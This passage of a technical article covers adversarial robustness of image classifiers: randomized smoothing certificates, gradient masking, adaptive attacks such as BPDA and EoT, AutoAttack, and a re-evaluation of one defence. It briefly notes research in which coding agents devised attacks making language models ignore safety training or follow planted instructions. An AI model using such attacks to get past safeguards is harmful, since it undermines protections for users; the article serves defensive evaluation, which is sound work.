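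The converse, that few errors under noise imply few adversarial examples, is false in general. An MNIST classifier could be correct on an image $x$ and everywhere further than 1 from it, but wrong at every other point. Noise with standard deviation 0.3 nearly always lands between 7.5 and 9.3 from $x$, so the classifier would make practically no errors under noise, yet an arbitrarily small change to $x$ would fool it. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this shape, but accuracy under noise can't rule out something like it, because in high dimensions Gaussian noise almost never lands in the immediate neighbourhood of an image.

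### Noise as a penalty on the gradient

Noise augmentation does change a network in a way that should help somewhat. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, restate a theorem that Bishop proved in 1995. For a network $f$ with a squared-error loss, training on inputs with Gaussian noise is equivalent, apart from higher-order terms, to minimising

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\|f(x)-y\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2\Big].$$

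The second term comes from treating the network as linear near each image, so that $f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\,\varepsilon$. Squaring the error gives three terms. One is the original squared error, and another averages to zero because the noise has zero mean. The third is the square of $\nabla f(x)\,\varepsilon$, which averages to $\sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. Campbell and colleagues add that a similar result holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

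Training on noise thus penalises steep gradients, and a network with shallower gradients responds less to small changes. But the penalty applies to an average over the training images, while a Lipschitz certificate requires a limit on the slope everywhere, and a network can be flat at an image but steep a short distance away. The penalty is also weak for the CIFAR-10 noise of 2017, where $\sigma^2$ is only 0.0025. For the MNIST noise, $\sigma^2$ is 0.09 and the penalty is much larger, but the typical noisy copy is so far from the original that the linear approximation may not hold.

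Training only estimates the average over the noise, by sampling noisy copies of each input. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, point out that this estimate can be poor when the input has many dimensions. The 2017 defence used ten copies of each image in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions. Alfadly and colleagues replaced the sampling with an approximate formula and matched the noise robustness that would otherwise have taken 3 to 21 times as much training data. But they measured resistance to random noise, and a better estimate of the average doesn't remove the gap between the average and the worst case.

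### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns accuracy under noise into a proof of robustness by changing how the system reaches its answer. Earlier researchers had proved weaker guarantees for the method, and Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be proved from the noise statistics alone.

The developer first trains an ordinary network $f$, the base classifier, with noise augmentation. This matters because images with heavy noise look quite unlike natural ones, and a network that has only encountered clean images may not recognise them. When someone submits an image, the system makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common answer. The idealised version of this vote is the smoothed classifier

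$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the leading class on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. The answer of $g$ can't change under any perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

If the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, this simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

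The formula comes from the case of a linear classifier. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The effect on the votes depends on $f$, but we know only $p_A$. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the worst case consistent with $p_A$ is a linear $f$ whose boundary is perpendicular to $\delta$. Since a share $p_A$ of the cloud is on the correct side, this boundary lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the image. The majority vote changes when the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. For any other $f$ with the same $p_A$, changing the majority vote takes a shift at least as large.

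Brau and colleagues connect this to the margin argument. After the transformation $\Phi^{-1}$, the vote probability has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma$ for any base classifier. The noise therefore sets the constant, which other designs have to control by constraining the weights.

The system estimates $p_A$ by sampling because it cannot be computed exactly for a neural network. In the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the system drew 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the leading class, then 100,000 new ones to count how often $f$ predicted that class. From this count it computed a lower confidence limit for $p_A$, with a failure probability $\alpha$ of 0.001, and used the limit in the formula in place of $p_A$. If the limit was not above one half, the system abstained. For each image, the chance that the system reports too large a radius is therefore at most 0.1%.

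The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the lower limit for $p_A$ is only $\alpha^{1/n}$. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the cap is about $3.8\,\sigma$ for 100,000 copies and about $1.5\,\sigma$ for 100. More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, increasing $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1.00 reduced accuracy on untouched images from 77% to 47%, while the share certified at a radius of 1.0 rose from zero to 22%.

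A perturbation just inside the radius doesn't change the ideal majority, but it may bring the vote close to a tie, and the system will then often abstain. Whether that counts as a successful attack depends on the threat model.

For $\sigma = 0.25$ and a lower limit of 0.99 for $p_A$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 \approx 0.58$, which exceeds the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The guarantee is much weaker in the L-infinity norm. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by $a$ produces an L2 change of $a\sqrt{3072}$, so the certificate covers only changes up to $0.58/55.4 \approx 0.0105$ per value, or 2.7/255. A guarantee at the common budget of 8/255 would require an L2 radius of 1.74. Cohen and colleagues certified at most 14% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.5.

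### A certificate for the vote

The proof depends only on how often the base classifier gives each answer on noisy copies, so it applies to any network, but the certificate guarantees nothing about the answer of $f$ on a single image.

The imaginary MNIST classifier $f$ above misclassifies every altered image within a distance of 1 from $x$. But nearly all the noisy copies fall outside that region, so the vote is almost unanimous. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and 100,000 copies that all agree, the smoothed classifier $g$ has a certified radius of about 1.14. This certificate holds for $g$ but not for $f$. The two classifiers always give the same answer only in special cases, such as when $f$ is a linear classifier with two classes.

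A developer who trains with noise and then runs the network once per image has completed only the first step of randomized smoothing and can't claim its guarantee. Drawing noise at test time without the statistical procedure and the proof doesn't provide a certificate either. Adding a vote over noisy copies of each image to the 2017 CIFAR-10 network would make small certificates possible. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05 and 100,000 copies, none could exceed a radius of about 0.19.

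Campbell and colleagues tried to avoid the repeated evaluations by retraining a single network, which needs only one pass per image, until its outputs approximated the average output over noisy copies of the image. They then put the network's output probabilities into the smoothing formula, but this gives a valid certificate only if the network reproduces the average exactly, which training can't ensure. Under a PGD attack on CIFAR-10, the median L2 distortion differed little between their network (0.77), randomized smoothing (0.74) and an undefended network (0.71).

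### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Smoothing and Lipschitz-constrained networks lead on certified L2 robustness, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). On the Lipschitz side, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, describe networks with up to two billion parameters and claim the best results of their kind on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their best CIFAR-10 network also trained on artificial images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise. The table compares their results with those that Cohen and colleagues got from randomized smoothing in 2019, in per cent:

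| Method | Data | Untouched images | L2 radius | Certified |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smoothing, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 77 | 0.25 | 61 |
| Smoothing, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 66 | 0.50 | 43 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 0.28 | 68.6 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 0.42 | 55.8 |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 57 | 1.00 | 37 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 57.0 | 0.14 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | ImageNet | 41.0 | 1.00 | 22.4 |

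On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt is more accurate on untouched images than the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, and it certifies more images at a radius of 0.28 than they did at 0.25. But at a radius of 1 on ImageNet, even the older smoothed classifier does much better on both measures. Its guarantee is probabilistic and the researchers tested it on only 500 images, but neither limitation is likely to explain a gap of about 15 percentage points.

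Other researchers have improved on these smoothing results, some within the same year. Many newer systems use a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier sees it, so the classifier needs less training on noise. The cleaned images still differ from natural ones, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that training the classifier to handle this difference raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.7% at a radius of 0.75 and 3.8% at 1.00, the best results at those radii. At radii below 0.50, a 2019 method that trains the base classifier on attacks against the smoothed one still did better.

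After training, a Lipschitz network needs far less computation than randomized smoothing. It gives an answer and a radius in one pass, whereas Cohen and colleagues needed about 100,000 passes for each certificate. On one graphics card, that took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. With 100 noisy copies, their system could give an answer without a radius in 0.15 seconds, but it abstained on 12% of ImageNet images. Today's hardware is faster, but cleaning every copy with a diffusion model adds computation. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which pairs such a model with a large ImageNet classifier, certified a sample of only 250 images.

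Guarantees for L-infinity budgets are still modest. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* states that converting L2 certificates from Gaussian smoothing gives state-of-the-art certified L-infinity robustness, so the small figure in the example above doesn't come from an outdated method. Applying the same conversion to LipNeXt's 55.8% result on CIFAR-10 gives a guarantee against changes of just under 2/255 per value, about a quarter of the budget most researchers use when testing defences with attacks.

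## Testing a defence by attacking it

Certificates offer little for an ordinary network trained with noise or given a new activation function, and nearly all the evidence comes from attacks. One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed attack supports the claim only if it would probably have found an adversarial example had one existed. Designers have often tested their defences with attacks that those defences had disabled. Much of the work in a good evaluation is therefore repairing the attack and testing it.

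### Building the attack

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack on a defence into four steps. The evaluator starts with code that takes an image and returns the defended model's class probabilities, then makes this code differentiable in order to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Next, the evaluator takes one FGSM step to check whether that gradient points in a useful direction. If it does, the evaluator extends the attack to many steps, as in PGD. Making the code differentiable is often the hardest part, because many defences process the image before classifying it or change the network in ways that leave no usable gradient.

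The attack also needs enough steps. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues say that gradient attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though some have needed a million. They advise evaluators to check that doubling the number of steps doesn't lower accuracy further, and to try at least ten random starting points. Limiting the attacker's computing time makes little sense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a defence isn't more robust because it makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one.

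Evaluators usually run several attacks, and the way they combine the results matters. For a set of attacks $A$ and $N$ test images, the right score is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a\in A}\;\mathbf 1\big[C(a(x_i))=y_i\big],$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the image that attack $a$ produces, and the bracket counts 1 if the model still classifies it correctly and 0 if not. An image thus counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose two attacks each fool half of the images. If they fool different halves, the model's robust accuracy is zero, but a table with one row per attack would show 50% twice.

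Searching for adversarial examples can reveal rare failures that random testing is likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. An attacker who follows the gradient may find it at once. But a search can also get stuck, and the defence then gets the same score as if there were nothing to find.

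### When gradients mislead attacks

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients fail to guide attacks to adversarial examples that exist nearby. It can arise by accident. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers all claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. After restoring useful gradients, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, without exceeding the budgets in the original papers.

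Saturation is one cause. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit $Z_i$ is $p_i - 1$ for the correct class and $p_i$ for every other class, where $p_i$ is the softmax probability. If the correct class's logit exceeds each of the nine others by 20, its probability differs from 1 by about two parts in a hundred million. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that difference away, so the loss becomes exactly zero. With a lead above about 104, the other probabilities also round to zero and no gradient remains. A designer could produce such leads by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which changes none of the model's answers.

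The remedy is to compute the loss from the logits, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does. The attacker minimises the margin $Z_y - \max_{i\ne y} Z_i$, whose gradient is always 1 for the logit of class $y$ and −1 for the largest other logit, however confident the model is. This doesn't help if the saturation occurs deeper in the network. A bounded ReLU has zero slope above its ceiling, so a unit above the ceiling passes no gradient back, even if a slightly larger change to the image would bring it below the ceiling again.

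Some defences contain steps that have no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine ICLR defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues got around this with a method they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence forwards to get its output, but computes the gradient as if the step were a smooth function. For thermometer encoding, the smooth function has a ramp in place of each jump. At a budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255), the designers' own attack had left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and BPDA reduced it to zero.

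Many defences clean up the image with some function $g$ before an ordinary network $f$ classifies it. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, the identity function can serve as the stand-in for $g$, which gives

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The attacker cleans the image, computes the network's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one. This gradient is approximate, so the attack may need more steps. The same method works when the cleaning is differentiable in principle but involves so many computations that the gradient vanishes during backpropagation. PixelDefend, another of the nine, cleans images with a generative model, and its designers dismissed an attack through the whole system as too difficult. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and BPDA lowered it to 9%. The stand-in belongs only on the backward pass. When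 Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack became many times less effective or failed.

Randomness causes a different problem, because the gradient changes from one run to the next. Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages it over $n$ independent draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of whatever the defence randomises:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_r\big[f_r(x)\big] \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

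As the number of draws $n$ grows, the random part of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, while the part that all the draws share remains. Ten draws per step were enough to reduce the accuracy of stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random units inside the network, to zero at a budget of 0.031. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. A second ICLR defence resized each ImageNet photograph at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible" and reported that 32.8% of images survived their strongest attack. No images survived EoT, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times they tested it.

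Numerical problems can also make gradients unusable. Stochastic activation pruning divided by numbers close to zero, which made the gradients explode until Athalye and colleagues fixed the calculation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found a defence that ended by computing $\log(\exp(z))$, which mathematically equals $z$ but makes the gradients unstable on a computer. The defence failed after they removed this step.

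A general method is to copy the defended model, remove the part that interferes with the attack or replace it with something simpler, attack the copy, and show the resulting images to the full model. This transfer attack is far stronger than usual because the copy shares nearly all of its parameters with the target. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfers from separately trained networks succeed less than half of the time, so such transfers can't normally refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

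If the loss is deterministic but jagged, the attacker can supply the randomness by averaging the gradient over random points around the image. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 points at each step and defeated an activation function designed to make gradients useless.

### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed for the specific defence being tested. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Many designers had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own.

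One noise-based detector shows how such testing can go wrong. It adds random noise to an image and measures how far the logits move, on the assumption that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than normal images. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They had tried EoT and found that it helped the attacks only a little.

Tramèr and colleagues looked at what the usual attacks produce. PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, so the model ends up more confident in the wrong class than it normally is in the right one. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, and a little noise carries the image back. Both kinds of image stand out. A better attack imitates a normal image. Tramèr and colleagues picked an unaltered image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

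$$\|Z(x')-Z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

so that the altered image $x'$ produced almost the same logits as $x_t$. Every such image fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When they added EoT to this objective, the detector caught none. EoT had been the right tool all along, but the designers had used it to maximise a loss that didn't correspond to evading the detector.

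Tramèr and colleagues claim only that nobody had shown the thirteen defences to work, not that the ideas behind them are worthless. Some other kinds of defence have withstood attacks much better. Athalye and colleagues could not undermine the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they attacked it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names only adversarial training and certified defences as having withstood adaptive evaluation. It adds that adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images and doesn't carry over from one threat model to another.

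### What AutoAttack covers

AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench leaderboard, was a response to badly tuned attacks. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, lists its four parts as APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square Attack. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, so nobody has to tune it. APGD-CE raises the cross-entropy loss. APGD-DLR raises the "difference of logits ratio",

$$-\,\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\ne y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}},$$

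where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 would saturate the cross-entropy but leaves this ratio unchanged. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

This combination catches many faulty evaluations. Talluri reports that when its creators, Croce and Hein, applied it to more than 50 defended models in 2020, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

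AutoAttack's settings are fixed, however, so it can't adapt to a defence that disables it in a new way. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles an attack for each defence from a library of known components. On 10 of 24 defences, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or better. Talluri cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. That attack targets models in which one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than another and misdirects the search.

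AutoAttack is particularly weak against random defences. Three of its four attacks follow gradients, and a single draw of the noise gives a poor estimate of the gradient. Carlini and colleagues found that gradient-free attacks also do poorly on randomised models. RobustBench therefore restricts its main leaderboard to models that always give the same output for the same image. This includes networks trained with noise and networks with a bounded ReLU, but excludes networks that add noise at test time.

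### Signs that an attack has failed

Some results can't occur if the attacks work properly. Athalye and colleagues list five that point to masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can do everything that FGSM can, so it must have got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. An attacker with more information shouldn't do worse.
- Some images survive an unlimited budget. The attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.
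- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more points within the budget.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, although every change that a small budget allows is also possible with a large one.

Designers have often published results showing that their attack was too weak, without noticing. An adversarially trained model with thermometer encoding was 80% accurate under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% accurate on images built to fool a different network. In the first evaluation of the 2017 noise defence, the search for the smallest distortion that would fool the network failed on about half the images even when the network had no defence.

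A plot of accuracy against the budget can show several of these signs at once if it covers a wide enough range of budgets. Accuracy should fall steadily and reach chance by an L-infinity budget of 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every image uniform grey. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so the median minimal distortion must also be less than 9.

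The absence of warning signs doesn't mean that the attacks work. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject noise into the network, although some masked gradients produce none of them. Athalye and colleagues had themselves said that the list might not cover every case. Comparing white-box with black-box attacks is especially uninformative for a randomised model, because the randomness can defeat both.

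Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which involves planting adversarial examples that the attack should find. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The evaluator keeps the defended network but replaces its final layer with one trained so that every test image has an adversarial example close by. In practice the new layer has only two classes, and the evaluator adjusts it so that random search doesn't find the planted examples too easily. The evaluator then runs the original attack on this altered network. Any failure must be due to a weakness in the attack, because an adversarial example is known to exist.

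Programmers call such a check a unit test, a small test with a known right answer. The defence's preprocessing, randomness and activation functions stay in place, so the attack faces most of the same obstacles as in the original evaluation. If the attack often misses the planted examples, the original evaluation is unreliable. Finding most of them is weaker evidence that the evaluation is reliable, since planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones.

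### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Zhang and colleagues used this test on a defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had proposed in 2024. The defence attracted interest because it seemed to offer high robustness without adversarial training and needed only one pass through the network per image. Its designers had tested it with AutoAttack. They had also shown that attacks on it produce recognisable features of the target class, which seemed to rule out masked gradients.

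The defence shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds Gaussian noise, enlarges the noisy copies to the original size and adds noise again. The released code also varies the contrast and colours at random. The network receives all these versions as one stacked input. Small classifiers attached to several of its layers each compute a logit for every class, and a function called CrossMax combines these logits. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits. For each class, it then subtracts the highest remaining value across the layers from all of that class's values. The final score of a class is its third-highest resulting value. A single layer that an attacker has pushed to an extreme score therefore can't decide the answer.

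The original attack passed the unit test on only 60% of images, missing the planted adversarial example in the rest. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the loss on a two-dimensional slice through the space of images, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example. The surface was full of spikes. Fixing the randomness made it much smoother, but it still had a pronounced local minimum where a gradient attack could get stuck. Averaging over many random draws removed most of the large spikes.

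Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with the released code and attacked it at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They used 100 test images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, and averaged ten runs. The accuracies were, in per cent:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
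| + transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| + EoT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| + further tuning | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps averaged out some of the randomness. That may also be why EoT added only about five percentage points on CIFAR-10, even though the defence uses a lot of noise.

The largest drop came from the simplified copy, in which Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with an average. They considered whether CrossMax's good results came from making the network more robust or only from masking the gradients. If CrossMax provided the robustness, images that fooled the copy should have failed against the full defence. They worked better than images built on the full defence itself, so CrossMax had mostly been making it harder for the attack to find images that fool the network.

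The attack in the last row uses more steps, up to 100 random draws per step, and a hinge loss, which depends on the margin between classes, instead of cross-entropy. These techniques weren't new, but they lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by another 16 points. A separate attack, built on APGD and run for 1,000 steps, lowered it to 13.8%. Both attacks failed on 10.9% of the images.

A figure near 11% measured on 100 images has a standard error of about three points from sampling alone, but the fall from 61.8% is far too large to be due to chance. The result applies only to the version that Zhang and colleagues could train. The original paper reported 72% on CIFAR-10, and its best results came from using larger models, training for longer and adding adversarial training. Neither those models nor the code to train them was public.

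The first version of this re-evaluation contained an error. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After $k$ stages, a pixel value could have moved by $k \times 8/255$. The perturbations were up to ten times larger than allowed, so a pixel value of 128 could end up anywhere from 48 to 208 instead of from 120 to 136. Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their claims.

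A simple check would have caught this error. The attack saves its final images to disk, and a separate short program loads them and the originals, confirms that no value differs by more than 8/255, and runs the unmodified defence on the attacked images. The program is separate because one that miscalculates the budget during the attack will probably miscalculate it again when checking its own result. Zhang and colleagues adopted this procedure for the corrected PGD attack.

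### Can AI agents do the evaluation?

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence requires its own analysis. Researchers have begun to test that claim using AI systems that write and run code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built a benchmark from 51 working implementations of defences in 46 papers and 24 from a Google self-study course, which rewrote known defences as simple exercises. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half its original level.

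The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones. The earlier preprint shows where a weaker model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed. It produced a working version of 31 of the 51 real defences, useful gradients for 22, a successful FGSM step for 13 and a successful iterative attack for 11. When following the gradient did not produce an adversarial example, the model never found the right fix.

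These models are more than a year old, and current ones are much better at programming, so the figures probably understate what an agent could do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that coding agents devised new white-box attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods, and recommends such automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating defences. The agents attacked language models, trying to make them ignore their safety training or follow planted instructions. If an independent program confirms that an agent's attack on an image defence works, the attack is as good evidence against the defence as a human's would be. An agent's failure is weak evidence of robustness, because agents have struggled most with masked gradients, the problem a low-compute defence is most likely to produce.

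### A protocol

The following steps apply to noise augmentation, test-time noise and new activation functions. Most come from the guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, who warn that no checklist can replace thinking about the particular defence.

1. Write down a claim that an experiment could refute, such as "at least 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 against an attacker with full access". Then freeze the defence. If it changes later, the adaptive attacks must start again.
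2. Train an undefended network of the same design, one network for each part of the defence alone, and one with all the parts. Repeat the training several times, so that differences between runs don't pass for effects of the defence.
3. Attack each network with at least 100 steps of PGD from ten random starts, using both cross-entropy and a margin loss on the logits. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. Try targeted attacks too, since they sometimes succeed where untargeted ones get stuck.
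4. Run AutoAttack, a gradient-free attack, and transfers from both the undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Treat the lowest result as a starting point for the adaptive attack.
5. Plot accuracy against the budget up to the point where only guessing remains, look for the five warning signs, and run the unit test with planted adversarial examples. If anything looks wrong, repair the attack before drawing conclusions about the defence.
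6. Save the altered images and check them with a separate program. Report the share of images that survive every attack, and publish the trained models and the code. With 1,000 test images, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

Noise augmentation needs the fewest special measures to test. Once trained, the network is deterministic and has ordinary gradients, so EoT and BPDA are unnecessary, and PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack should work without changes. The main danger is that training has flattened the loss around the original image, which can cause FGSM and other attacks with few steps to miss adversarial examples, so random starts and many steps matter most. Attacks under both the L2 and L-infinity norms are worth running, because the noise wasn't designed for either. Accuracy on noisy images isn't evidence of general robustness, because the network was trained on such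 images. The comparisons should include adversarial training, because a defence that takes little compute may beat an undefended network and still be much worse than this established method.

With test-time noise, the evaluator should first fix a single draw of the noise and attack the resulting deterministic model. If this fails, the attack has a fault unrelated to randomness. Once it succeeds, the evaluator restores the noise, adds EoT and increases the number of draws until accuracy stops falling. Ten draws were enough against stochastic activation pruning, whereas Zhang and colleagues saw improvements up to about 100. Transferring adversarial examples from a copy of the model without noise is a useful second attack. If the system also rejects suspicious images, the attack's objective must include getting past that check.

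Evaluators of a randomised model also need a rule for what counts as an error. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied misclassified some unaltered images in 5% to 10% of attempts, so an attacker could resubmit one of those images until the model got it wrong. At an error rate of 5%, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one error. The evaluator should report average accuracy over repeated runs, the share of images that the model gets wrong every time, and both figures for unaltered images. If the system takes a vote over many copies of an image with Gaussian noise added, the attack should target the vote. A randomised-smoothing certificate can also supply a lower bound on accuracy under attack, which attacks alone can't establish.

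For a new activation function, the evaluator should first measure how many units have zero slope on test images and how large the gradients are at the input. If many units are saturated, BPDA is the natural remedy. With a bounded ReLU, for example, the forward pass keeps the ceiling while the backward pass uses the gradient of an ordinary ReLU. A second attack can craft adversarial examples on a copy of the network with a much higher ceiling, or none, and test them on the real network. If the loss is jagged, averaging the gradient over random points near the image may help, and repeating an attack with 64-bit numbers shows whether rounding made it fail. Because the network is deterministic, gradient-free attacks are informative here, and one that beats the gradient attacks is a clear warning that those attacks are unreliable. The evaluator can also vary the ceiling $t$ and check that robustness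 disappears as the function approaches an ordinary ReLU.

Designers now often add a new activation to adversarial training. To show that the activation helps, the combination has to score higher than adversarial training alone. The attack used during training also needs the same repairs as the one used for testing, or the network learns to resist only a weakened attack. Thermometer encoding failed in this way. Combined with adversarial training, it scored 80% under its designers' attack but 30% under BPDA, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone.

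## Experiments on changing the activation function

People who propose a new activation function usually make one of two claims. The stronger claim is that the activation makes a network robust after ordinary training, but several well-known defences of this kind failed once other researchers fixed the attacks used to test them. The other claim is that a better activation adds a few percentage points of robust accuracy to adversarial training. This has much better support, although an activation that helped in one experiment has reduced robustness in others.

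### New activations with ordinary training

Bounded ReLU belongs to the first group, and on its own it made attacks only 4% or 5% harder in the 2017 re-test. Earlier that year, Nayebi and Ganguli took the idea of limiting signals further in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They added a penalty to the training loss that pushes each unit towards the flat parts of its activation function, where a small change to the unit's input barely alters its output. They reported that these saturated networks resisted gradient attacks on MNIST, including iterative ones, without training on adversarial examples.

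The flat parts also block the gradient, much as a saturated softmax does. A sigmoid unit has output $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and slope $s(1-s)$, and in 32-bit arithmetic the computed slope is already exactly 0 at $z = 20$. Later in 2017, Brendel and Bethge published a comment on the paper that traced the failed attacks to such numerical limits. The attacks succeeded once they applied a simple method to stabilise the gradient estimates. They concluded that nobody had yet shown the robustness of saturated networks to be more than a numerical artefact.

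Stochastic activation pruning, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018, modifies the activation function's output. For each image, it keeps a random sample of units, favouring those with larger activations, and sets the rest to zero. It divides each remaining activation by its probability of being kept, which preserves the average signal. A unit with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being kept is multiplied by 10,000 when it is kept. These large multipliers cause the exploding gradients that Athalye and colleagues had to fix before their attack could reduce the defence's accuracy to zero.

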